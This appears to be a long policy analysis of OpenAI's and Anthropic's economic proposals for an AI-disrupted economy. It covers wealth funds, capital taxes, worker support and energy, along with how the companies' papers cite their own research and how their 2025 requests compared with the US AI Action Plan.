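Later reports provide some of the missing numbers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Calls for New Industrial Policy as Superintelligence Era Approaches* puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion after its latest funding round. In early July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described preliminary talks on a public ownership deal. Tom's Hardware reported that Altman's idea would also take equity from other AI companies, though Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. A bill from Senator Bernie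 Sanders would put 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies into a fund. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion, which implies the companies are worth about $14 trillion.

The payments below are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume the fund pays out 4% of its value each year to 340 million people, roughly the whole US population.

| What the fund holds | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person |
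|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | about $5 |
| 5% of AI companies worth $14 trillion | $700 billion | about $82 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | about $824 |

Sanders's office promised $1,000 a year, which would require paying out nearly 5% of the fund instead of 4%. Alaska's oil-funded scheme paid each resident $1,312 in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). To pay that much nationally at a 4% payout, the fund would need about $11 trillion, or four-fifths of the value of all the companies in the table. Even if OpenAI became ten times as valuable, a 5% stake in it would pay each person only about $50 a year.

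The fund would also need cash to make payments. A fast-growing company usually spends its money on expansion and pays no dividends, so the fund would have to sell some of its shares each year or delay payments. Alaska's fund, by contrast, began with oil revenue, which comes in as cash.

OpenAI's April paper didn't say how large the public's stake should be. Sanders then announced his plan, and Altman told him that he too wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but couldn't support 50%, according to Fortune (2026). The 5% figure came out the following month, so it may be as much a counter-offer to Sanders as a development of the April paper. It also isn't clear that a 5% stake would work the same way as the April proposal. If the government simply held the shares, Congress could spend the proceeds on anything, and citizens might never receive a payment. The government would also own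 part of companies whose models it might need to block.

Anthropic prefers individual accounts, at least to begin with. The federal government already has a programme, "Trump Accounts", that puts starting money into an investment account when a child is born. Anthropic would make the programme permanent and extend it to young adults and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain or move house. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes this proposal as more targeted to AI than the existing accounts.

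Anthropic suggests paying for the accounts partly with equity in AI companies, but doesn't say whether the companies would donate or sell it, or how much each person would get. A $1,000 deposit growing at 5% a year would be worth about $1,630 after ten years, less than two weeks' pay for a typical full-time American worker. Anthropic says the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon, and gives this as a reason to start early.

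### Taxing capital instead of wages

Social Security, the American public pension, depends mainly on a tax on wages. If a company replaces a worker earning $60,000 with software, the pension system loses about $7,400 a year, even if the company earns more profit and pays more corporate tax. OpenAI and Anthropic both worry that this could happen across the economy. Anthropic adds that the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, so as income moved from workers to owners, the government would collect a smaller share of a growing economy just when it needed to support more people.

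OpenAI's options are higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income or on "sustained AI-driven returns", and perhaps taxes "related to automated labor". Congress would have to pass any of them. OpenAI's founders, staff and investors would pay a higher capital gains tax if they sold shares at a profit after a stock market listing. A tax on sustained returns might exempt a company that was still spending more than it earned. A tax on automated labour would probably fall on OpenAI's customers, and would be hard to design because a tax office can't easily count the people a company would have hired without AI. OpenAI would balance these taxes with credits for companies that keep and retrain their staff.

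Anthropic lists more options for its top tier, including a consumption tax, which everyone would pay, even people who had lost their jobs to AI. Of these options, a levy on AI use would affect Anthropic most directly. The government could base it on revenue, computing power or tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. A flat charge per token would raise the price of a cheap model by a larger percentage than that of an expensive one, while a levy on revenue would raise both by the same percentage.

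Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a little more definite in an essay released around the same time. Fortune (2026) reports that he suggested funding a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. In its framework, Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but doesn't define that share. In an older list of possible policies, Anthropic suggested that governments might consider taxing automation under moderate disruption. The new framework puts all new taxes in the top tier.

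### Help for workers

Many Americans get health insurance through an employer and can lose it with their job. OpenAI proposes portable benefits, so that healthcare, retirement savings and training would follow workers from job to job. Each employer could, for example, pay into an account that the worker owns. But the summary in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* doesn't explain who would pay when someone has no employer, the most important case if AI destroys jobs.

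OpenAI also wants governments to encourage employers and unions to try a four-day, 32-hour week. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*, the conditions are "no loss in pay" and unchanged output and service. Someone who goes from 40 hours to 32 must produce 25% more per hour to maintain their output. Unless AI makes that possible, the employer pays for the shortfall until the trial ends. OpenAI doesn't specify what incentive the government would offer.

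Employers would need a strong incentive to share productivity gains with their staff, because a company whose staff had become 25% more productive could instead dismiss a fifth of them and keep the savings. The same problem affects OpenAI's proposal for "efficiency dividends", which says companies should use some of what AI saves them to improve pensions, healthcare and childcare. OpenAI proposes nothing to make them do so.

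Anthropic argues that a company that slows automation alone will lose business to those that don't, so any limit has to apply to all of them. If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to "manage the pace of displacement". This might cost Anthropic more than any other proposal in these documents, since some companies presumably buy its models to save on staff. It is also one of the vaguest proposals, because Anthropic doesn't say whether a regulator would limit layoffs, charge companies for them or restrict how companies could use AI.

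Its other proposals are closer to existing programmes, and the government would pay for most of them:

- **Wage insurance** would top up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. If the programme covered half the difference, someone who went from $60,000 to $45,000 would get $7,500 a year for a limited time. Anthropic doesn't propose a percentage or a cap.
- **Unemployment insurance** would last longer in every state once unemployment rose far enough, without Congress having to act each time. States would first need to replace computer systems that buckled during the pandemic.
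- **Basic needs relief** would provide monthly payments to people who had used up their unemployment benefits, and to new workers who had searched for a job without success. People who took jobs in fields such as nursing or teaching that lacked staff could get more.

In the top tier, unemployment benefits would gradually shift from being based on past earnings towards a common minimum. Anthropic thinks it would be hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former cashier after both have been out of work for years. It also proposes spending more public money on jobs that people may continue to do better than AI, such as teaching and care. OpenAI has a similar idea, and adds a "family benefit" for people who look after relatives.

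Both companies want extra support to begin automatically when economic indicators cross a threshold. Anthropic mainly uses the unemployment rate because it is familiar and governments measure it often. But that rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and counts someone who moved from a good job to a bad one as employed. Anthropic recognises this and says governments should also watch wages, workforce participation and labour's share of national income. It doesn't say what should happen if these fell sharply while unemployment stayed at 5%.

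### Power and data centres

The 2025 Blueprint contains the most direct requests for public money. OpenAI asks for "dramatically increased federal spending" on power and data transmission, and for federal backstops for large AI projects. A backstop moves some of the risk of failure from investors to the government. With a purchase commitment, the government agrees in advance to buy what a project produces, such as electricity from a new plant. With a credit enhancement, such as a loan guarantee, it helps the builder borrow at a lower interest rate. A guarantee that cut the rate on a $10 billion loan by one percentage point would save the borrower $100 million a year, but taxpayers could lose billions if the project failed.

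OpenAI argues that private markets may not be able to pay for everything AI needs. The Blueprint also says that about $175 billion in global funds is waiting to be invested in AI projects, and that the money will go to Chinese-backed projects if America doesn't attract it. Both claims can be true if the infrastructure costs far more than $175 billion, but OpenAI doesn't give a total. The Blueprint says the country should treat the new infrastructure as "strategic national assets" but doesn't say who would own it.

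Other requests would cost the Treasury less. In "AI Economic Zones", governments and companies would work together to speed up permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors. People living near the projects might be worse off, depending on which checks the zones shortened.

By April 2026, OpenAI's proposals were more favourable to taxpayers. It said data centres should "pay their own way on energy" so that households did not subsidise them. It still wanted public-private partnerships to build high-voltage lines, but said these should protect taxpayers from commercial losses and lower household energy bills. Eryk Salvaggio, an AI researcher writing for Tech Policy Press, points out that OpenAI also asked for subsidies and investment credits for energy, so taxpayers would still contribute.

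A data centre can pay for all the electricity it uses while households share the cost of a power line built mainly to serve it. Whether it has paid its own way therefore depends on which costs one counts. State regulators usually decide how to divide such costs among customers, and OpenAI's pledge would mean much more if it came with a rule for them to apply.

### Proposals that would help the companies, and those that would cost them

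Several of these ideas would bring the companies customers. OpenAI's proposed "Right to AI" would have governments treat AI as essential infrastructure and make sure that people could afford it, possibly by subsidising access. Workers would get small grants and shared services to start businesses that use AI. In the 2025 Blueprint, OpenAI also asks states to make it easier for schools to buy AI tools. Anthropic's proposed tax credit for retaining staff would go to companies that move workers into new roles "when adopting AI", so it would in effect make adopting AI cheaper. OpenAI would also gain from the energy proposals, because a shortage of power limits how many data centres anyone can run.

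These proposals might still be good policy. New power lines can reduce household bills, and free access to AI could help people who can't pay for it. But they need more outside scrutiny than proposals such as portable benefits, from which OpenAI appears to have little to gain.

A smaller group of proposals would have the companies give something up, most clearly by donating shares or paying taxes on AI profits or tokens. The Blueprint would require AI companies to provide computing power to public universities, although students who learned on a company's systems might later become its customers. Anthropic wants AI developers, including itself, to report how customers use their models and what happens to those customers' workers. Economists would find this information very useful, but some of it could be commercially sensitive.

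The benefits would generally arrive sooner than the costs. OpenAI wants grid expansion to start immediately but leaves the design of new taxes for later, so a legislature that acted only on OpenAI's most developed ideas would spend public money on infrastructure and raise none from AI companies. Anthropic has a better reason to delay new taxes, because economists commonly recommend that governments borrow to support people during a temporary slump. Anthropic would seek new revenue if job losses seemed permanent.

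Anthropic has also made voluntary funding commitments. Fortune reports $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme for people early in their careers.

### How people received OpenAI's April paper

OpenAI presented the paper as an attempt to start a conversation and called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It said that being responsible meant innovating in policy as well as in products, and that the changes governments were considering, mostly updates to existing policies, fell well short of what AI would require. Given that aim, it is fairer to judge the paper on whether its ideas were new and whether OpenAI would do anything to advance them than on its lack of tax rates.

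Some readers praised the paper. Nathan Calvin, usually a critic of the company, told Goldman that it was "a real improvement". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* called it more visionary and comprehensive than anything public institutions had produced, but warned that such proposals would probably serve the company's own interests. The blogger nickmvincent thought many of the ideas were "quite good" and hoped the industry would take them seriously.

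Soribel Feliz, who had heard the same ideas in the Senate, thought they were sound but said OpenAI had named solutions without building "real mechanisms to achieve them". OpenAI's wealth fund supports her point, because it is less specific than an earlier proposal, People's Policy Project's *Social Wealth Fund for America*. Under that proposal, each American would own one share that they couldn't sell, the government would gradually add stocks, bonds and property to the fund, and the owners would receive a dividend every year.

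Lucia Velasco was more positive. She told Goldman that OpenAI was right to say governments were behind, and that most of them still treated AI as a technology problem when it was changing the structure of the economy. But she worried that OpenAI had more at stake in the debate than anyone else, and she wanted others to join the conversation it had started. By June, many had. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) called the flurry of proposals on AI and work "a soup, not a plan".

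Salvaggio was harsher and called the paper a "policymercial", or marketing in the form of policy. His best example is the section on AI-first entrepreneurs, which he says gives state and federal government no stated role and mainly describes what people could do with AI. He also objects that the wealth fund would enrol every citizen in "a generative AI mutual fund" and make social programmes depend on the industry's success. That dependence is a real danger if the fund holds mostly AI shares, as in the 5% plan. The more diversified fund described in the April paper would reduce the danger, but someone would have to pay for the other assets.

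Anton Leicht's charge of "regulatory nihilism" rested on the argument that changes this large need years of hard political work and won't simply emerge as an alternative to regulation. A company can therefore praise them with little risk while opposing the more modest rules that legislators might pass. Leicht thought OpenAI could answer the charge if the industry put its political money and lobbying skill behind the ideas, but he was not optimistic, given the paper's vagueness and timing.

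## What the documents cite and who checks them

The most detailed figures on what AI companies cite come from their public comments, because US agencies post the comments they receive. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues published a study of the evidence in long comments on AI from companies, universities, campaign groups and others.

### Citations in public comments

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its official notices, and selected 40 dockets on AI from ten agencies. A docket is the file an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. The researchers kept only dockets that had led to guidance, a report or some other response, which suggested that the agency had taken the comments seriously. They then dropped near-identical copies from letter-writing campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came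 from individuals. This left 2,664 of the 13,698 comments.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to copy out each citation and the sentence it supported. They checked the results against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false citations. That is good enough for comparing large groups, as long as the model didn't miss more citations from one group than from another. It was worse at identifying authors' affiliations, scoring 0.70 and missing about a third of them.

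Just over half of the 26,540 citations pointed to websites, about a fifth each to research articles and government documents, and the rest to legal sources.

Longer comments contain more citations, so a simple count would favour whoever wrote the most. Tran and colleagues therefore used a regression, which estimates how much each factor matters while holding the others constant:

log(expected citations) = a + b + 1.26 × log(length) + organisation effect + docket effect

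Here b depends on the type of commenter and is zero for businesses. The last two terms account for organisations that always cite heavily and for dockets where comments tend to cite more. For universities b is 0.876, so they cite e^0.876, or about 2.4, times as much as businesses in comments of the same length. Doubling the length also multiplies the number of citations by about 2.4 (2^1.26), so a business would have to write roughly twice as much as a university to cite as many sources.

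The first two columns of figures below come from this equation. The last two cover only citations to research articles.

| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Ratio to businesses (95% confidence interval) | Cited research that was the commenter's own | Own research cited as preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.62 (0.48–0.79) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 15.6% | 64.1% (75 of 117) |
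| Trade groups and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.67 (1.33–2.08) | 1.6% | 28.6% (2 of 7) |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.15 (1.29–3.59) | 15.6% | 18.5% (5 of 27) |
| Civil society | 9.3 | 2.32 (1.83–2.95) | 13.7% | 48.6% (87 of 179) |
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.40 (1.74–3.32) | 40.3% | 38.5% (178 of 462) |

The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade groups cited research no more than businesses did, but they cited legal sources about three times as often and government documents about twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies writing informally and associations making the legal case. If so, a company's own comment shows only part of the evidence that its industry gives an agency.

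About half of business comments contained a self-citation, and no type of commenter differed reliably from any other. The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves unusually often, because an earlier study of public health consultations had found that food companies did. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all the self-citations, and 22 of those 38 were civil society groups or universities.

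When companies cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints. This is the figure that looks worst for them, but it rests on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study. Preprints are also normal in this field, making up 42% of all the research that commenters cited, and 44% of them later passed peer review. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses "most often" refer to their own research, but this contradicts their figures, in which universities did so far more often. The data support only the narrower claim that when businesses cite their own research, it is more often work that has not been peer reviewed.

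Only 792 of the 3,817 self-citations the study counted were to research articles. The others presumably led to the organisations' own websites, which host blog posts and white papers, to which the distinction between a preprint and a refereed article doesn't apply.

### What this means for information capture

Tran and colleagues found "little support" for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Businesses didn't cite more technical literature than other commenters, so they don't seem to be overwhelming officials with references.

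This is weaker evidence against Wagner's original version, which was about volume. The regression compares comments of equal length, which removes much of the volume that worried Wagner. A company could send 80 pages with few citations and look modest in these results, though an official would still have to read all 80. The researchers also excluded extra attachments, such as appended reports. And a company can frame an issue, as OpenAI did with its history of the car, without citing anything.

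The researchers think the risk comes from the few organisations, of any type, that repeatedly submit their own evidence. They also note that industry has other ways to influence policy, including lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

The study's biggest limitation as a source on OpenAI or Google is that "business" covers every company that commented, from any industry. An insurer would count the same as a frontier developer, and the researchers don't report AI developers separately. They accuse industry of hypocrisy for demanding "evidence-based policymaking" while citing little evidence. That criticism would be fair for a company that did both, but the category is too broad to show that the same companies did.

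The self-citation figures probably also omit more self-citations by businesses than by universities. To spot a self-citation, the researchers had to link both the commenter and the source to the same organisation, and affiliation records are less complete for websites, which businesses rely on, than for research articles. The paper is unclear about its sample, too. It describes 40 dockets but lists only 26 for one of its main models, even though that model includes all 2,664 comments.

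The number of citations also doesn't measure the quality of the evidence. A company reporting a test of its own model may have nothing to cite, while a campaigner can easily cite 20 sources that all agree. Tran and colleagues nevertheless use Pielke's terms to label businesses "issue advocates" and civil society groups "honest brokers". An honest broker is supposed to widen a decision-maker's choices, but the researchers acknowledge they didn't record which choices any comment favoured.

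### The sources in three company papers

Counting the sources in AI companies' own papers avoids the problem of the broad category. The table covers three papers that make economic arguments: OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework, and *The Participation Economy*, which OpenAI wrote for G20 ministers and published in September 2026. Each source counts once, and counts as the company's own if the company published it.

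| Paper | Distinct sources | Company's own | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Economic Blueprint (January 2025) | 14 links | 7 | 50% |
| Anthropic, Economic Policy Framework (June 2026) | 37 works in 30 footnotes | 3 | 8% |
| OpenAI, *The Participation Economy* (September 2026), first ten pages | 8 links | 6 | 75% |

The Blueprint's share rises to 57% if Altman's personal blog counts as OpenAI's. The six remaining links all appear in the foreword, beside examples of people using OpenAI's tools, and several lead to announcements by partners such as the defence company Anduril and the Tribeca film festival. The Blueprint therefore links to no outside source for any of its policy recommendations or for its history of the car. The page that explains the $175 billion waiting for AI projects has only one link, which goes to an earlier OpenAI paper on infrastructure.

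Some of this self-citation is reasonable. OpenAI's own help pages are the obvious source to cite for how users can control the company's handling of their data. Self-citation is harder to justify when the claim is about the world economy.

Most of the figures in *The Participation Economy* come from OpenAI's records of its users. For example, OpenAI reports on how people use Codex, its coding agent. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of Codex users who requested a task that would take a person more than eight hours rose from almost nothing to over 25%. An AI model estimated task lengths for a random 0.1% of individual users, and OpenAI says to treat the thresholds as directional. It also says the figures describe what people asked for, not what Codex finished.

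Private knowledge like this makes company papers worth reading, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the analysis, so readers have to trust both the data and OpenAI's decision about which results to include. The two outside sources don't help much. One is an experiment with 6,000 office workers in which generative AI cut their time on email by about three hours a week but made no significant difference to meetings. The other is census figures showing that applications to start businesses have increased since ChatGPT's launch, which could have many other causes.

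Anthropic's paper cites mainly academic economists and government auditors, and it reports some evidence against its own proposals. It says that American research on wage insurance found good results but that those from Canada and Germany are "less encouraging". It also warns that tax credits for keeping staff can keep unproductive companies in business. A legislator who read only this paper would know the likely objections, which is more reassuring than its low rate of self-citation.

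The Anthropic document cites fewer sources for its boldest claims. It cites one paper each for the possibility that output doubles while wages collapse, the argument for slowing the rollout of a disruptive technology, and the prediction that taxes will capture a shrinking share of the economy. The economist Anton Korinek co-wrote all three papers. This may be because few economists have worked on these questions.

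Three papers are too few to rank the companies. Anthropic wrote about unemployment, which economists have studied for decades, while OpenAI often wrote about products less than two years old. The count is also based on who published each source, so it would not show whether a company had paid or later hired an outside economist.

### Review before and after publication

Companies say little about how they check policy papers before release. Lawyers and communications staff presumably read them, but their job is to protect the company, and a wrong claim can still be legally safe and good publicity. OpenAI says its policy and research teams developed the ideas in its April 2026 paper together. The researchers may well have caught mistakes, but they couldn't judge the paper as outsiders because they had helped write it. An advisory council can include outsiders, but the company chooses the members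 and usually decides whether to share their objections.

OpenAI also invited feedback on the April paper after publishing it, and in a June post it reported more than 400 responses and closed the inbox. Its August post, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes more than 400 responses to a "call for proposals", from applicants who had each suggested a project. If these are the same responses, many of them were applications for OpenAI's research grants, and those applicants had a reason to avoid criticizing OpenAI. OpenAI does not explain in either post what respondents thought of its ideas or whether it changed any.

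The law requires most federal agencies to post the comments they receive, but companies can keep theirs private. One of the few public responses is under OpenAI's newsletter, where a reader posted a rebuttal written by a chatbot. Its reasonable objection was that a country that taxes AI capital heavily may lose investment to one that doesn't.

OpenAI gave grants to 14 projects, which will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models. It says it wants independent organisations to challenge assumptions, including its own, and some of the projects could do that. The Tax Foundation, for example, will compare ways of taxing AI by criteria such as simplicity and economic efficiency, and may find that OpenAI's suggestions do badly. The European Centre for International Political Economy has less freedom, because its project includes developing a framework for the "Right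 to AI" that OpenAI proposed. The results are due in 2027.

Two other recipients, Windfall Trust and the Institute for Security and Technology, have also published commentary on AI companies' proposals. Anyone who reads their future work on OpenAI should know about the grants, though the grants don't make the existing commentary wrong.

Anthropic says its research fund will gather evidence on which policies "might actually work". One of the fund's five priorities is giving workers a stake in AI-driven growth before disruption arrives, a policy that Anthropic's framework already recommends. Researchers could still find that the idea fails, but they would be starting from Anthropic's list of solutions.

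An outside evaluator can review a company's documents more strictly than its lawyers and communications staff can, because the evaluator can disagree with the company in public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which cover the dangers of the company's own models. A similar review of a policy paper couldn't settle questions of value, but it could check OpenAI's figures on Codex or the $175 billion estimate if OpenAI provided the data.

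Critics who write without an invitation don't have such data. Tech Policy Press published Salvaggio's attack on the April paper within two days, and Nemitz followed later that month. Both could read the proposals as closely as anyone and point out what was missing. That works for a paper made up mostly of ideas, but much less well for one like *The Participation Economy*, whose argument depends on data that only the company has.

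### Whether staff can publish unwelcome findings

When a company cites its own research, readers also need to know whether its researchers could have published the opposite result. The public evidence on this is mostly about OpenAI and comes from former employees.

Fortune (2024) reported in October that OpenAI was breaking up its AGI Readiness team, which worked on preparing for very advanced AI, and moving the staff to other teams. The team had included a group of economic researchers. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left the company and said that independence would give him more freedom and time to work on industry-wide problems.

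According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, WIRED reported in 2025 that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about releasing negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the team, had left that September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes his farewell message, in which he told colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the team left. Cunningham now works at METR.

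OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and expanded its economic research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, a short summary of the WIRED report. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had argued that OpenAI should behave as a responsible leader and take charge of how things turn out. His argument has some merit, because a company that expects to put people out of work should do more than publish studies about it. But it could also justify holding back a bad result until the company has a solution to announce with it. Hiring a chief economist shows that OpenAI takes the subject seriously, but Cunningham hadn't disputed that.

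The accusation relies on unnamed sources and on one man's message to his colleagues, and outsiders can't compare what OpenAI published with what it withheld. OpenAI still writes about job losses. In a workforce blueprint from October 2025, a month after Cunningham left, OpenAI (2025) said that some jobs would disappear and that it aimed "to be first to truth about AI's impacts". OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026) reported that workers in the jobs at most immediate risk of automation were no more worried about losing them than most other workers. These publications rule out a complete ban on the subject, but OpenAI could still be choosing carefully which results to publish.

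Selective publication would mislead readers even if every published result were correct. Suppose a team ran ten studies and withheld the five that were unfavourable to the company. Referees could approve the other five, and a policy paper that cited them would look well sourced, but readers would still get the wrong impression. The danger is much greater in *The Participation Economy*, which relies on OpenAI's own data throughout, than in Anthropic's framework, where most of the sources are outside the company's control. Anthropic's proposal to legally require AI developers to report how customers use their models would help, because companies would have to release even unfavourable figures.

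## Company proposals compared with American laws and plans

It is easy to compare a company's proposals with a law or plan, provision by provision, because both documents are usually public. A match does not prove that the company got its way, though people often conclude that it did. Officials may have taken the idea from someone else who wanted the same thing, or planned it before anyone asked, or the company may have copied the government.

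### How much a match proves

A match is evidence of influence only so far as it is likelier with influence than without. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(match, if officials gave weight to the company's request) ÷ P(match, if they did not)

A ratio of 1 means the match is worthless as evidence, and a ratio of 10 means it is fairly good.

In March 2025, while the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan, nearly every large AI company asked for faster permits for data centres and power plants. Meta also asked for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centres, so that builders who disturbed streams or wetlands could rely on one standard permit instead of applying project by project. The probabilities below only illustrate the arithmetic.

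| Request | Chance of a match with influence | Chance without | Likelihood ratio | Chance of influence after the match, if it was 25% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permitting | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 27% |
| Nationwide Clean Water Act permit | 50% | 5% | 10 | 77% |

The last column comes from multiplying the starting odds by the ratio. For example, a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, and multiplying by a ratio of 10 gives odds of 10 to 3, or 77%. Faster permitting was popular enough that the White House would probably have proposed it anyway, so the match on permitting barely changes the estimate.

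The result depends on whether others made the same request. If a trade association had also requested the water permit, the chance of a match without Meta's influence might be 25% instead of 5%. The ratio would then fall to 2 and the chance of influence to 40%. If Meta belonged to the association, some of the remaining 60% would still reflect Meta's influence through the association.

Text comparison also can't detect a rule that lobbyists persuaded officials to leave out of the first draft.

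### What the companies asked for in March 2025

President Trump ordered the Action Plan in January 2025, in an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The White House science office then published a request for information, which closed on 15 March and drew 10,068 comments. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), closely examines 45 of them, including 16 from large technology companies. It also uses a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify all 10,068 by type of commenter and by "worldview", such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate".

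The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last category is less useful than its name suggests, because it includes private individuals, PepsiCo and the US Chamber of Commerce.

The worldview labels are also uncertain. Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on about 85% of them in a trial, but two models can make the same mistake. Carvão and colleagues report no test against a large hand-labelled sample. They instructed the model to label a commenter a "national security hawk" for stressing American leadership in a global race. The RFI was about how to sustain American dominance in AI, so many commenters would have used that language whatever they believed.

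The close reading is more valuable here because it quotes the submissions with page numbers. The paper came out in June, a month before the Plan, so the researchers couldn't have selected requests to match the Plan. The paper had no formal review, and Carvão is a former IBM executive who now advises start-ups.

Almost all the large companies wanted public and private investment in energy and computing. OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for federal law to override state AI laws. Microsoft and IBM emphasized public trust more, though they too preferred voluntary standards. Anthropic, the exception, said developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. It also wanted stronger export controls.

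The companies also disagreed about open models. Meta and IBM argued that openness made AI safer and the country more competitive, while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some model weights. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one, saying "we need both". These disagreements help in detecting influence because no version of the Plan could satisfy every company.

### Checking the matches in the AI Action Plan

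The White House published the Plan on 23 July 2025. In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper from Georgetown University, Dinesh compared it with the submissions of seven companies and concluded that the companies had successfully advocated for several provisions. The paper is useful because it gives page numbers for both the Plan and the submissions. But it discusses only five of the Plan's 30 policy goals, four as matches and one as a mismatch. It gives no rule for choosing them, and someone looking for mismatches might have chosen different goals.

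According to Dinesh, the similarities "should not be attributed to coincidence", because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider relevant comments. That duty applies when an agency makes a binding rule, as in the procedure that Tran and colleagues describe. The Plan recommended actions to federal agencies and bound no company, so the White House could lawfully have published it without reading any comments. Even in rulemaking, an agency must consider comments from every side, so the duty can't explain why one side did better than another.

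The most specific matches concern permits. OpenAI had asked for "categorical exclusions" under the National Environmental Policy Act, which spare certain kinds of project a full environmental review, and the White House recommended new ones for data centres. It also told agencies to explore whether a nationwide water permit, which Meta had requested, was needed. It added that builders should not have to notify the government before starting work, a detail not in Meta's request as Dinesh reports it.

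Given these matches, officials probably drew on industry submissions, though it is not certain which ones. President Biden had already ordered agencies to speed up permits for AI data centres on federal land in January 2025. In June, the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues the water permits, proposed adding data centres to an existing nationwide permit for commercial buildings. Meta could still have been the source of the idea, since its submission came before the Corps' proposal, but the idea was circulating in government before the Plan appeared. The Plan also proposes only to "explore the need for" a permit, not to create one.

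**Open models.** The White House's Plan recommended a "supportive environment" for open models. Dinesh attributes this largely to Meta, wrongly claiming that no other top AI company had discussed the issue. OpenAI discussed it in the submission that Dinesh analysed, and Carvão and colleagues also found support for open models from IBM, Intel and Cloudflare. The Commerce Department had recommended against restricting open models in July 2024, so Dinesh is also wrong to call the Plan the first major federal endorsement of them. Officials had their own reason to act too, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model in January 2025. Meta may have influenced the recommendation, but the match between its proposal and the Plan is poor evidence that it did.

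**State laws.** In the Plan, the White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, and to limit the money if those rules might make it less effective. It added that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws. Dinesh describes the Plan as "functionally enacting federal preemption", but a state that accepted the loss of funds could keep all its laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked for much more, but their request was unpopular in the Senate, which had just voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

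Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model for national security risks, and it wanted to preserve the AI Safety Institute. Dinesh matches this with a recommendation to publish evaluations of Chinese models, but those evaluations were meant to find out whether the models repeated Communist Party talking points. A much closer match is the recommendation that CAISI, the renamed institute, evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers.

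This match is better evidence than the one on permitting in general, because the institute's survival was in doubt after Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. But the institute already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon had also asked for federal work on evaluations. The White House did not adopt Anthropic's further suggestion to make tests compulsory.

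In Dinesh's paper, export controls are the mismatch between what the companies proposed and what the White House recommended. Google, OpenAI and Meta had asked for looser controls in various ways, but the White House recommended stronger enforcement to stop advanced chips from reaching adversaries. Dinesh takes this to mean that national security concerns outweighed what the industry wanted.

AI companies did not share one position on exports, so the Plan did not simply override industry for the sake of national security. Google had objected to the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which capped chip exports to many countries, and OpenAI had wanted more countries in the rule's least restricted tier. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the whole rule. Both companies therefore had most of what they wanted on this point before the Plan came out, which a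 reader of the Plan alone would miss. Google's submission had also asked for more resources for the bureau that enforces export controls, including for work against smuggling. Stronger enforcement partly matched Anthropic's proposal for agreements with countries at high risk of chip smuggling.

OpenAI had asked the government to preserve AI companies' ability to train models on copyrighted material, and Google had argued for fair use and similar exceptions, but the White House left copyright out of the Plan. Carvão and colleagues describe a group of 463 comments, most of them deeply hostile to AI. A dominant theme was that training on creative work was theft. Officials may have wanted to avoid that fight or leave the matter to the courts.

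At the Plan's launch, though, Trump said that a successful AI programme couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book that a model had learned from. The companies take the same position, which the Plan itself leaves out. The speech doesn't bind judges, but agencies may take it as a sign of what the president wants.

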